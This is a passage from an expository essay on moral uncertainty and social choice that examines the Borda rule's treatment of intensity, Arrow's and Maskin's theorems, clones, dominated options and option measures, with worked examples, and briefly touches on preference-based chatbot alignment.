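for large numbers of options, which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A method called Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, achieves this bound. The Borda rule's distortion is at most the square of it, about 6.4 in the example, and for large β it is at least roughly β.

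In practice, developers also keep the trained chatbot close to its original behaviour. Under this constraint, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

These guarantees get worse as people's answers become more reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that once people always choose the option they value more, their comparisons no longer reveal how much more they value it. A moral theory ranks options without random error, so a person like Julia has this problem from the start.

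### The case for ignoring intensity

Someone who thinks value systems only rank options can reject the concept of distortion, because a total value exists only if the systems share a unit. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that they assume comparing values across systems makes sense, and that this assumption doesn't hold in every setting. The unit-sum and unit-range conditions create a common unit by stipulation.

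Unit-sum scaling also requires a meaningful zero, which interval-scale value systems lack. Scores of 10, 9, 0 and scores of 110, 109, 100 represent the same system, but scaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.53, 0.47, 0 for the first and 0.34, 0.34, 0.31 for the second. If there is no fact about an option's total score across value systems, the Borda rule can't be faulted for choosing an option with a lower total.

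This reply is convincing for purely ordinal value systems, but not for systems that also measure the sizes of differences and lack only a common unit. A fair coin toss between x and y has a value of 0.5 on each system's own scale, while b has a value of 0.002, so both systems rank the toss above b. Both also rank B above a fair coin toss between A and C, by 9 to 5 on one scale and 90 to 50 on the other. Neither comparison needs a common unit or a common zero. Yet the Borda rule picks b over x and y, and scores B no higher than A or C.

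Another defence appeals to fairness. MacAskill and colleagues quote Lockhart's comparison with democracy, where every qualified voter's ballot counts equally, however strong their preferences. Andrew Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness can't show how two theories compare. But they think "equal say" makes sense when there is no fact about how the theories compare, because the person deciding shouldn't favour one theory through an arbitrary choice of unit.

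They give the example of average and total utilitarianism, which rank populations by average and by total wellbeing. If we match the two theories' units in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will decide almost every real question about population size, but if we match them in a world with an enormous number of people, average utilitarianism will.

Equal say doesn't require discarding strength of preference, however. Lockhart used the equal-say argument to defend range normalization, which picks B in the case of A, B and C, and MacAskill and colleagues use it to defend variance normalization. Sen pointed out that setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 is no more obviously fair than setting the worst to 0 and the sum to 1. This makes it harder to choose a normalization, but it isn't a reason to use rankings when strengths of preference are available.

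Ignoring intensity also prevents fanaticism, where a theory with very little credence determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The left room has an even chance of containing four people, and the right room has one person visibly in danger. The robot gives 99 per cent credence to a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1 per cent to a deontological theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right because of the theory with 1 per cent credence. A method that used only rankings would choose the left room, by 99 to 1.

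With many options, the Borda rule gives weaker protection. Suppose that, among 101 options, a theory with 99 per cent of the weight ranks L first and R second, while a theory with 1 per cent ranks R first and L last. If each option scores one point for every option ranked below it, L averages 99 points and R averages 99.01, so R wins. To be guaranteed a win here, an option must be ranked first by theories with more than 100/101 of the weight, which is slightly more than L's 99 per cent.

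Methods that keep the scores can also protect against fanaticism. Szabo and colleagues replace the average with a weighted median, or with an average that leaves out the extremes, and prove that the median version is not fanatical at all. With only two options, range normalization also gives the same result as counting weights, because each theory's preferred option then scores 1 and the other scores 0.

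The argument from fanaticism is hardest to apply in the setting for which MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule. They observe that if there is no fact about how two theories compare, it makes no sense to say that one generally has higher stakes than the other. Fanaticism can therefore arise only when theories are comparable, and then a theory's high stakes are part of what it implies. Ignoring them would sometimes protect the robot from an extreme view, but at other times it would deprive the poorer students of information they badly need.

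The argument has more force for parties dividing control of something they share. They are people, so fairness applies to them directly, and they cannot exaggerate the stakes in a ranking. But Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can sometimes gain under the Borda rule by misreporting their order.

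## Are Borda points a hidden measure of intensity?

The Borda rule uses only rankings, but it converts them into points and adds those up, with each step up a ranking worth the same number of points. Tarsney (2017) objects in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that these equal steps make sense only if the ranking stands in for hidden amounts of value.

In elections, voters often care more about some differences between candidates than others. Someone who has seen only their ballots might guess that a typical voter's first and second choices are about as far apart as her second and third. If that guess is right, Borda points roughly track how much each candidate would please the voters. A purely ordinal moral theory ranks options but includes no amounts by which one is better than another. Tarsney asks why third-from-last place should then add exactly twice as much to an option's score as second-from-last.

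"Twice" is accurate only for the simple count, but every version of the rule puts equal steps between adjacent ranks, and the objection is to those equal steps.

Tarsney makes the point more generally in *Vive la Différence?*. Infinitely many sets of numbers fit any ranking. If a theory only ranks the options, nothing in it favours one set over another, so whoever picks one adds information that the theory lacks.

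MacAskill's treatment of ties shows the problem most clearly. In his thesis, he rescales each theory's scores so that they all have the same variance. But a ranking has no variance until someone turns it into numbers. Tarsney imagines a choice among a million options, in which ten theories agree that only 100 are serious candidates. Nine of the theories rank the other 999,900 options without ties, while the tenth ranks them all as tied. Those ties bunch the tenth theory's scores together, so the rescaling stretches them.

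How far it stretches them depends on the numbers we start with, even when the rankings are the same. If we number the places 1, 2, 3 and so on from the bottom, one step among the serious candidates counts about 500,000 times as much for the tenth theory as for any other. The tenth theory then decides the choice even with only 1 per cent of the credence, as Tarsney says. If we start from the full Borda scores, one step counts only about 58 times as much, and the other nine theories can outvote the tenth when they agree.

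Tarsney's case doesn't depend on the charge of arbitrariness, though. He concedes that it is hard to establish, because people can find some argument for almost any rule, and he thinks Borda scores have the best claim to be a non-arbitrary way of turning rankings into numbers.

### Points as a way of deciding

MacAskill and colleagues describe the Borda rule as a way to reach a principled decision when theories are incomparable, not as an account of how they compare. They were replying to Sepielli's objection that a similar method implies inconsistent comparisons between theories, but the reply also applies to Tarsney's objection. Similarly, a football league can give three points for a win and one for a draw without claiming that a win is three times as good.

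This answers the complaint that the rule misdescribes ordinal theories, but it doesn't explain why the steps should be equal. Many football leagues used to give two points for a win, and switching to three can change who finishes first, so a league needs some reason for its choice. Defenders of the Borda rule also need a reason for equal steps, and it can't refer to amounts of value.

In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) treats combining rankings under uncertainty as a problem of rational choice for one person. He suggests that moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal", in which case strength of preference is irrelevant to that person's problem.

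The head-to-head margins described earlier are the best candidate. An option that loses every head-to-head contest has only negative margins, so its Borda total is below zero. The totals add up to zero, so some other option must have a higher total. Tarsney notes that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule with this and a few related guarantees.

The person who earlier gave 1, 0.7 and 0 points, so as to avoid the worst option, has no such guarantee. Suppose the value systems have these weights:

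| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49 |
| C, B, A | 49 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 |

B loses to both A and C by 51 to 49. On her scoring, B still wins with 68.6 points, against 50.7 each for A and C. If second place is worth 0.5 points, B comes last with 49, behind A and C with 50.5 each.

This argument for equal steps doesn't mention amounts of value. It won't convince everyone, because the person in the example can reply that B lost both contests very narrowly and that value systems with only 2 per cent of the weight rank it last. But she now has to defend choosing B over A and C when, in each comparison, value systems with most of the weight rank B lower.

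### Arrow's theorem

Tarsney also objects that, under the Borda rule, A's lead over B on a value system grows with the number of options ranked between them. Tarsney finds this plausible only if that number is an imperfect sign of a hidden fact about how much better A is than B on that value system.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition that forbids any influence of this kind. He considered rules that combine individual rankings into one overall ranking, and he wanted them to meet four conditions.

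- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an overall ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Pareto:** if everyone ranks x above y, the overall ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the overall ones.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.

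Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. The conditions don't require people to count equally, so the theorem also covers value systems with different weights. Following the most likely theory makes that theory a dictator, though it meets the other three conditions. Deciding each pair of options by majority weight meets the independence condition, but the results can form a cycle, which leaves no overall ranking.

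A simplified argument shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose there are three equally weighted value systems, and a rule treats all systems alike and all options alike. The first system ranks the options x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Two of the three systems put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x. Under the independence condition, the rule must treat all three pairs the same way. If a two-to-one split put either option ahead, the overall ranking would be circular, so a two-to-one split must produce a tie.

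Suppose the second system's ranking changes to z, x, y. All three systems put x above y, so by Pareto x is above y overall. But z leads both x and y by two to one, so z ties with both. Then x and y must tie, which contradicts Pareto.

### Maskin's weaker condition

The usual argument for Arrow's independence condition is that it prevents spoilers, candidates who change the winner by drawing first-place votes away from a similar rival. Maskin (2022), in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, agrees that a good rule should prevent this, but argues that Arrow's condition is stronger than necessary and rules out any response to intensity.

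In his example, 45 per cent of voters prefer x to y and 55 per cent prefer y to x. Only z's position in the first group's ranking changes. The points below are 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third.

| First group (45%) | Second group (55%) | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | y, x, z | **145** | 110 | 45 |
| x, y, z | y, x, z | 145 | **155** | 0 |

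The winner changes from x to y, although nobody has changed their mind about the two. Arrow's condition forbids this, but Maskin thinks it is reasonable. The first group's ranking of z between x and y suggests that the gap between x and y is large for them, and z is not a spoiler, since nobody ranks it first. If a rule can use only rankings, the options ranked between x and y are the only evidence of how much a person prefers x to y, and Arrow's condition excludes that evidence.

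Maskin therefore proposes a modified condition. The overall order of x and y must stay the same if every person keeps both their order of x and y and the number of options between them. This still rules out plurality and runoff voting, but it allows the Borda rule.

He then proves that the Borda rule is the only one that meets modified independence, unrestricted domain and four other conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike. If x moves up relative to y in some rankings, this must break any tie between them in x's favour, and the result must not change from y winning to x winning without a tie on the way. Finally, if several separate groups each reach the same overall ranking, without ties, its top option must stay on top when the groups merge. Maskin calls this ranking consistency. It is much weaker than the consistency condition in Young's theorem, and almost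 every standard voting method meets it.

The theorem suits credences well. Maskin assumes a continuum of voters, so only the proportion of voters with each ranking matters, and credences are proportions of this kind. He also assumes that individual rankings have no ties, though he expects the result to hold with ties too.

One step of the proof shows where the equal spacing comes from. In the circle of rankings, we again give a third of the weight to each of x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. The three options are placed symmetrically, so they must tie. Two thirds of the weight puts x one place above y, and one third puts y two places above x. x and y can therefore tie only if a two-place lead counts exactly twice as much as a one-place lead. Modified independence extends this to any other rankings with the same leads between x and y.

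Nothing in this step refers to intensity, which helps defenders of the Borda rule against Tarsney. But the step works only if we already accept that the number of options in between may matter, and Maskin justifies that by appealing to intensity. Someone who thinks value systems are purely ordinal needs another reason. Arrow's theorem provides part of one, since it shows that a rule without a dictator can't always produce a ranking from each pair of options in isolation. It doesn't show that she should count the options in between rather than use some other feature of the rankings.

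Maskin's reason for using rankings also applies less well to moral theories. He thinks people have intensities of preference that we can't reliably observe. We can check whether someone prefers x to y by offering her the choice, but no similar test shows by how much. Lotteries reveal her attitude to risk, which he regards as different from intensity. Someone deciding between moral theories already knows what they imply, so she doesn't need such a test.

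### Rules far from Borda

Maskin's theorem requires ranking consistency. An earlier version of his paper didn't state this condition, although, as Maskin acknowledges, the proof implicitly used it. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructs rules for three options that meet all the other conditions, including modified independence, but are far from the Borda rule. Such rules exist for infinite electorates and for large enough finite ones.

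Gendler's rules do agree with the Borda rule when every ranking comes from the circle above. In those rankings, x is either one place above y or two places below it, and symmetry determines how many one-place leads offset a two-place lead. When people may submit any of the six possible rankings, x can be one or two places above or below y, and symmetry is not enough to determine how all four leads trade off.

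This doesn't give a morally uncertain person much reason to use one of Gendler's rules. If her consequentialist theories, taken together, gave the same overall ranking as her other theories, it would be strange to reject the option at the top. But she needs that extra principle to get equal steps, because letting the number of options in between matter isn't enough.

### Estimating sizes from ranks

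Maskin describes one situation in which rankings do contain information about intensity. Suppose a voter's values for x, y and z are drawn independently from some distribution, and an observer knows the distribution but sees only the voter's ranking. The expected gap between x and y is larger if the voter ranks z between them. This justifies counting a two-place lead for more than a one-place lead, but not for exactly twice as much.

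The right number of points for each place depends on how values are distributed. If every value system's values come independently from the same distribution, the best estimate of an option's value on one system is the average value for its place in that system's ranking. We therefore get the highest expected total by giving each place points equal to that average and choosing the option with the most weighted points. This scoring rule is the Borda rule when the averages are evenly spaced.

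The average values at each rank are evenly spaced for a uniform distribution, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Three random values cut the range into four pieces with the same average length, so from lowest to highest the values average 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With m options, the kth lowest value averages k/(m + 1), so the steps are equal for any number of options.

An exponential distribution has many small values and a few large ones. If its mean is 1, the lowest of three values drawn from it averages 1/3. The amounts by which the other two exceed the lowest follow the same distribution, so the smaller of these amounts averages 1/2. By the same reasoning, the highest value exceeds the middle one by 1 on average. The three values therefore average 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, and the average gap between the top two is twice the average gap between the bottom two. With ten options,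 the top gap is on average nine times the bottom one.

The table gives the ideal number of points for second place when first place is worth 1 and last place 0. The third row reverses the exponential distribution, so the values are losses and large losses are rare. The last row uses a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 1.25, which occasionally produces enormous values.

| Distribution | Average worst | Average middle | Average best | Points for second place |
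|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Exponential | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 1/3 |
| Exponential losses | −1.83 | −0.83 | −0.33 | 2/3 |
| Pareto | 1.36 | 2.27 | 11.36 | 1/11 |

With three options, any symmetrical distribution gives second place half a point. With four, symmetry doesn't guarantee Borda's equal steps; for a standard bell curve, the average steps from worst to best are about 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73. Lowering the exponent of a Pareto distribution towards 1 brings the points for second place towards 0, as in plurality voting.

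Anyone who makes the statistical argument has to accept Tarsney's main point, because the argument depends on the assumption that every value system has amounts of value on a shared scale and we merely don't know them. It can support the Borda rule for voters, or for moral theories whose details someone hasn't worked out, but not for theories that have no amounts. Even for voters, somebody has to know the distribution. Maskin suggests that surveys could reveal it, but there is no obvious population of moral theories to survey.

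### When a few outcomes matter most

Some moral theories don't spread value evenly across options. MacAskill and colleagues mention a form of total utilitarianism with a very high upper limit on value and a very low lower limit, on which most options are roughly similar and a few are extremely good or extremely bad. On a theory with a low upper limit and a very low lower limit, most options are close to the best possible and a few are disastrous. If we score the options on these theories with Borda points, the step into disaster counts for no more than a step between two nearly equal options.

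This doesn't always affect the decision. Julia's retrial wins whenever second place is worth more than 1/66 of a point, so it would win with the points from any row of the table. The earlier choice between x, b, c and y is more sensitive to the points used. One value system ranks them x, b, c, y and the other y, b, c, x, and the Borda rule picks b. But if the values come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the four places average 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Across the two systems, x and y then each total 2.33, and b loses with 2.17. Here the gap between first and second place is only twice the gap between second and third, whereas in the original example the favourite was worth 500 times as much as b to the system that preferred it.

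If someone knows the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes a theory ranks, she can use them instead of Borda points. If the theory really only ranks outcomes, it doesn't imply that a few of them matter far more than the rest, so the Borda rule isn't wrong to ignore that possibility.

The hardest cases lie between these two. A Kantian may be sure that murder is far worse than lying, and that lying is only somewhat worse than failing to help, but be unable to put a number on either gap. If those are the only three options, the Borda rule puts the same number of points between murder and lying under her theory as between lying and failing to help.

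## What happens when options are split, added or removed?

The Kantian's points also depend on what else is on her list. Suppose she could also break a promise, which her theory ranks between murder and lying. The gap between murder and lying then doubles from one place to two, although her opinion of them hasn't changed. Every Borda score depends on the whole list of options, so anyone using the rule has to know what belongs on the list and what counts as one option rather than two.

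### Splitting an option

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case from the philosopher Graham Oddie. A runaway train is heading for five people working on the track. Sophie can flick a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. She can push a large man in front of it, which will kill him but stop the train. Or she can do nothing.

| Value system | Weight | Ranking |
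|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40 | flick, push, nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 30 | nothing, then flick and push tied |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30 | nothing, flick, push |

Because of the tie, we need the full Borda score, which is the number of options ranked below an option minus the number ranked above it. Flicking the switch totals 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing the man −90, so Sophie should flick the switch.

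Suppose Sophie notices that the switch works whether she flicks it left or right. The two flicks are clones, meaning they don't differ in any way that matters to any value system. But if they count as two options, doing nothing rises to 60 while each flick stays at 50, and she should let the five people die.

This follows from the head-to-head margins. Doing nothing beats flicking the switch by 60 to 40, so each extra way of flicking it gives doing nothing another 20 points. The ways of flicking tie with each other, so they gain no points from one another. Flicking beats pushing by 70 to 0, with the simple Kantian indifferent, so extra ways of pushing the man help flicking most. The table shows how the verdict changes as we count more ways of doing each thing.

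| Ways to do nothing, flick, push | Do nothing | Each flick | Each push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40 | **50** | −90 |
| 1, 2, 1 | **60** | 50 | −160 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 80 | **120** | −160 |
| 2, 1, 1 | **40** | 30 | −110 |

MacAskill and colleagues call this sensitivity bizarre. It also affects variance normalization. In their example, one system scores four options 18, 16, 6 and 0, and another scores them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of scores have a variance of 54. Splitting the last option into two clones changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second system's scores have to shrink relative to the first's. Range normalization avoids the problem because repeating a score doesn't change the highest or the lowest.

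Voting theorists use "clone" more broadly, for candidates with no outsider ranked between them on any ballot, even if voters prefer one to another. Nehring (2018) notes in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* that many theorists follow Nicolaus Tideman in requiring that extra clones never change the result.

### Adding an option that nobody would choose

Suppose a value system with a weight of 60 ranks x above y, and one with a weight of 40 ranks y above x. With only these two options, x wins by 60 to 40. Then a third option, z, is added, and both systems rank it below y. The first now ranks the options x, y, z and the second y, z, x. If each option earns a point for every option below it, multiplied by the system's weight, y wins with 60 + 80 = 140, ahead of x with 120 and z with 40.

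The winner has changed from x to y, although neither system's ordering of x and y has changed. Economists say that y dominates z, meaning that every value system ranks y above z, so nobody who could have y would choose z.

Maskin defends the Borda rule by arguing that z's place between y and x may be evidence that the second system strongly prefers y to x. Nehring thinks this depends on what we know about z. If z is y with a few pennies thrown away, we could have predicted its place in both rankings, so adding it gives us no new evidence about x and y. If we know z only by a label, its place might give us a slight reason to think better of y. A person choosing between moral options is usually in the first situation, because she knows what the options are.

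Even where z provides some evidence, the Borda rule has no limit on how much such options can count. Let p be the fraction of the weight that favours y over x, and add k options that the two systems rank in the same positions as z. Then y's lead over x is

p(k + 1) − (1 − p)

When p is 0.4, one added option makes y win. When p is 0.01, 98 added options produce a tie and 99 make y win. Nehring uses such a 99-to-1 split to argue that the rule is unreliable. The earlier case in which a theory with 1 per cent of the weight prevailed among 101 options has the same structure, since R dominated the 99 options that filled out the list.

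An option is Pareto efficient if no other option dominates it, and Nehring reports that we can make any such option the Borda winner by adding enough suitably chosen dominated options. If we add a slightly worse version of an efficient option A, placed just below A in every ranking, A gains a point from every value system, while a rival gains a point only from the systems that rank it above A. Since no rival dominates A, for each rival there is at least one system that ranks A higher. A therefore gains on every rival with each addition and eventually overtakes them all.

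This is a serious weakness when several parties share a fund and each can propose ways to spend it. A party with a 1 per cent stake could propose its favourite programme along with 99 slightly wasteful versions of it. If everyone ranked the options honestly, that favourite could beat a programme that the other 99 per cent preferred. A person deciding between moral theories can produce the same effect on her own by describing one course of action in more detail than another.

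### Removing an option that lost

In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Jason, a manager at a sales company, must hire one of three applicants. A is a single mother with no other work options. B, a recent graduate from a privileged background, is the best qualified. C is a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason has 30 per cent credence in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, because hiring A would be compassionate. He has 30 per cent credence in a non-consequentialist view that ranks them B, C, A based on qualifications, and 40 per cent in a consequentialist view that ranks them C, A, B based on benefit to society.

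With one point for each applicant ranked below, the totals are:

- A: 30 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 100
- B: 30 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 90
- C: 30 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 110

C wins. A footnote in the book gives the same totals but misprints one of the terms and the final order. If A then withdraws, Jason should hire B, who had come last, because two of the three views, with 60 per cent of the weight, rank B above C.

This violates Contraction Consistency, the condition that removing only options that weren't among the winners should leave the winners unchanged. Arrow's independence condition, by contrast, keeps the list of options fixed and changes the rankings. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explained the appeal of Contraction Consistency to Muehlhauser (2014) with the example of a diner who prefers blueberry ice cream to strawberry. When she hears that the restaurant also has chocolate, she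 switches to strawberry. She could have reason to pay to find out whether the restaurant has a flavour she knows she won't order.

Other rules have the same problem as the Borda rule in Jason's case. Head to head, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Whichever applicant a rule picks, one of the other two would beat that applicant if the third withdrew. So any rule that lets the greater weight decide between two options must violate Contraction Consistency here, unless it declares a three-way tie. The Borda rule's sensitivity to splitting and to dominated options is a stronger objection to it, because some voting rules are immune to both.

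MacAskill and colleagues also question the main reasons for wanting Contraction Consistency. One is that people who violate it may lose money on a series of swaps that returns them to their original option. If Jason has picked B, he might pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. MacAskill and colleagues doubt this argument and cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that people with circular preferences needn't be open to such exploitation. For example, if Jason foresees the whole series of swaps, he can compare keeping B with paying three fees to get it back, and every view he takes seriously favours keeping B.

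Another reason is that violations invite tactical voting. If the virtue theory's ranking were misreported as B, A, C, then B would beat C by 120 points to 110, and the theory's second choice would win instead of its last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories can't lie. That reply doesn't apply to parties sharing a fund, because they can misreport their rankings.

### Giving options sizes

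To solve the splitting problem, MacAskill and colleagues add an option measure, an idea they credit to Owen Cotton-Barratt. The measure assigns each option a size, and the sizes add up to 1. When we split an option, its parts divide its size between them. An option's Borda score on a value system is the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it.

Suppose Sophie's three options each have a size of 1/3. Their weighted totals are:

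- Do nothing: 30 × 2/3 + 30 × 2/3 − 40 × 2/3 = 13⅓
- Flick the switch: 40 × 2/3 − 30 × 1/3 = 16⅔
- Push the man: −40 × 1/3 + 40 × 1/3 − 30 × 1/3 − 30 × 2/3 = −30

Sophisticated Kantianism contributes nothing to flicking's total because the options above and below it are the same size. If we split flicking into left and right, each of size 1/6, the two together still take up 1/3. Doing nothing stays at 13⅓ and each flick gets 16⅔, so Sophie should flick the switch, in either direction. The totals would also stay the same if the two flicks had unequal sizes.

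The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options. If the options below x have sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on without end, their sizes add up to 1/2, whereas without sizes x would have no Borda score.

However, an option measure protects only against exact clones. Suppose x and y each have a size of 1/2, and y then splits into two versions of size 1/4, a better one that we still call y and one that wastes a little money, z. The totals are now 10 for x, 15 for y and −35 for z, so y wins again, even though z's size came entirely out of y's. In general, y beats x whenever dominated options ranked like z have a total size greater than x's margin over y, which is 0.2 here. With the 99-to-1 split, they would have to fill more than 98 per cent of the option space.

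### Where would the sizes come from?

MacAskill told Muehlhauser that the idea of size is intuitive. His example was that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with one's left hand at 3 p.m. tomorrow. That seems right, but the second possibility is part of the first, so no measure will make it larger. The example doesn't help us compare options that don't overlap, such as flicking a switch and pushing a man.

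Sophie needs that comparison. MacAskill and colleagues note that their argument would work just as well if the three options started with unequal sizes. It's true that splitting would still make no difference, but the verdict itself can change. If flicking, pushing and doing nothing have sizes f, q and n, their head-to-head margins give doing nothing a total of 20f + 20q and flicking a total of 70q − 20n. Since f + q + n = 1, doing nothing leads by

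20 − 70q

So Sophie should flick the switch only if pushing the man takes up more than 2/7 of the space (about 29 per cent), even though pushing him comes last either way.

Tarsney objects that nobody has found a principled way to set these sizes, and that natural ways of doing so could make the verdict depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose we measure each option by the range of bodily movements that would carry it out, and find that doing nothing takes up 40 per cent of the range and the other two options 30 per cent each. Then Sophie should flick the switch. If a railing blocks half the ways of pushing the man, pushing falls to about 18 per cent of the remaining range. Sophie should then do nothing, even though the railing doesn't affect what any value system implies about flicking the switch.

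Other measures avoid the problem with the railing but have similar ones. We could assign larger sizes to options with shorter descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language. We could use the probability that someone would give each option before seeing any evidence, but people may reasonably disagree about these probabilities. Counting every option equally is also a choice of sizes, and that choice caused the problem with the switch.

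Nehring proposes generalised Borda rules as a remedy. These rules multiply each head-to-head margin by a weight for the opposing option, and the weights can depend on the rankings. He suggests that dominated options should get no weight and that clones should share their weight. A measure-based Borda rule has the same form but a different purpose, and its weights come from facts about the options.

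The difference matters for Sophie. No value system ranks pushing the man above flicking the switch, and two rank it lower. If we therefore give pushing no weight, we compare only flicking and doing nothing, and doing nothing wins by 60 to 40 however many ways there are to flick the switch. MacAskill and colleagues designed their measure to preserve the original verdict, but that verdict depended on giving enough weight to pushing, which she has no reason to choose.

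Nehring's remedy doesn't help Jason, because each applicant is some value system's favourite. The winner there also depends on size. If B and C are the same size, C wins only if A takes up more than a fifth of the space. If A's share falls below that, B wins, as it did when A withdrew.

### Available options or all conceivable ones?

One way to satisfy Contraction Consistency is to make scores independent of which options are available. Narrow scoring, which all the examples so far use, counts only the options open to the person choosing, while broad scoring counts all conceivable options. Under broad scoring, an applicant's withdrawal changes nobody's score, so the remaining applicants keep their order. Making a dominated option available has no effect either, because it was already counted.

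But broad scoring can give odd results even in a choice between only two options. MacAskill described such a case to Muehlhauser. One theory, with 99 per cent of the credence, ranks A above B, and another, with 1 per cent, ranks B above A. Choosing A seems obviously right, but under broad scoring the result also depends on how many conceivable options each theory ranks between them. Suppose that, by size, a thousandth of all options lie between A and B on the first theory and half of them do on the second. If each option's score is the size of the set of options ranked below it, then, weighted by credence, the first theory gives A a lead of 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 and the second gives B a lead of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so B wins.

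MacAskill said this looked like "faking" sizes of difference where there are none. Tarsney's complaint that Borda points are a hidden measure of intensity is especially strong here, since options that nobody could take are enough to overrule views that hold 99 per cent of the weight. Broad scoring is also very hard to use because, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, we would need to know roughly where each available option falls among all possible ones, and we have little idea how to find out.

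They tentatively prefer narrow scoring, although they think someone who finds Contraction Consistency compelling could reasonably choose the broad version. Intermediate possibilities include scoring over all the choices a person faces in her lifetime, or all the choices that anyone ever faces, both of which Tarsney mentions when considering the scope of normalization methods more generally. Either would keep scores steady from one decision to the next. But Sophie's decision at the switch would then depend on choices she will face in retirement, or on choices that strangers face.

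Tarsney also cites an argument by Sepielli against very narrow methods. These methods compare theories differently from one choice to the next, so they can require someone to make a series of choices that she knows in advance is worse than another available series, according to every theory she takes seriously. This happens to Jason if he decides on each swap separately. He can avoid the loss by deciding on the whole series at once, but he then has to score a longer list of options, and a different applicant may then come out ahead.

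### A continuum of possible futures

With a short list of options, we can at least count each one once. But a choice about the long-run future may involve a continuum of possibilities, and counting doesn't work there because every stretch of the continuum contains infinitely many options.

Suppose the possible futures differ only in how far from Earth people eventually settle, from zero up to some maximum distance. One value system, with a weight of 60, always prefers settling further away. Another, with a weight of 40, prefers greater distances only up to halfway. It ranks every future beyond halfway below all the futures up to that point, and ranks those beyond halfway lower as the distance increases.

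Only settling out to the maximum or stopping halfway can win. The maximum is best on the first system and worst on the second, so it scores 60 − 40 = 20 on any measure. Stopping halfway scores 40 for being best on the second system, plus 60 times the size of the futures short of halfway minus the size of those beyond it, with the subtraction done first.

If we measure futures by distance, the two stretches are equal in size, so the difference is zero and the halfway future wins by 40 to 20. But we could equally well measure futures by the volume of space that people settle. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so the futures short of halfway take up only 1/8 of the range. The halfway future then scores 40 + 60 × (1/8 − 7/8) = −5, and settling out to the maximum wins.

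Each calculation uses the same futures and the same two rankings. Probability theory has a puzzle of this kind, Bertrand's paradox, in which treating all possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how we describe them. Tarsney uses such paradoxes to cast doubt on the idea of giving theories "equal say", since there are many ways to equalise theories and none stands out. The parallel is even closer for an option measure, which has to spread sizes over possibilities just as a probability distribution spreads probabilities.

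We can avoid the problem in this example by giving dominated futures no weight. Both value systems rank every future short of halfway below the halfway one, so those futures get no weight. The two systems rank the remaining futures in opposite orders, and the maximum distance wins whether we measure by distance or by volume, because the first system has more weight. But this works only because the remaining disagreement is so simple. If several value systems had preferences that formed a circle, like those in Jason's case, there might be no dominated futures to remove, and the choice of measure could again decide the result.

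## Do other ranking-only rules do better?

The Borda rule needs an option measure because every option on the list affects every other option's score. Several other ranking-only rules each give the same verdict however finely we divide the options. MacAskill and colleagues still reject most of them because of how they respond to changes in the weights. Their main example is a case called Tactical Decisions.

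Jane, a military commander, must take aid through enemy territory to a distant town. She has four options:

- **A:** bomb an enemy hospital as a distraction. This kills 10 civilians, but all 100 soldiers on each side survive.
- **B:** bomb an ammunition factory. This kills 10 engineers, and 90 soldiers on each side survive.
- **C:** go in moderately armed without attacking first. On each side, 75 soldiers survive.
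- **D:** arm her soldiers much more heavily. Of her own soldiers, 95 survive, but no enemy soldiers do.

She takes five moral views seriously. They differ over whether enemy soldiers' deaths matter and over how bad it is to kill someone as a means to an end.

| Value system | Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| T1: utilitarianism | 5/16 | A, B, C, D |
| T2: partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | D, A, B, C |
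| T3: mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | D, A, C, B |
| T4: moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | B, C, D, A |
| T5: thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | C, D, B, A |

Jane then hears new arguments for T5 and raises its weight to 5/20. The other four keep their relative proportions, with weights of 5/20, 3/20, 3/20 and 4/20. MacAskill and colleagues have no intuition about what she should do in either situation. They care only about whether the change makes the result better or worse by T5's standards.

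### Looking only at favourites

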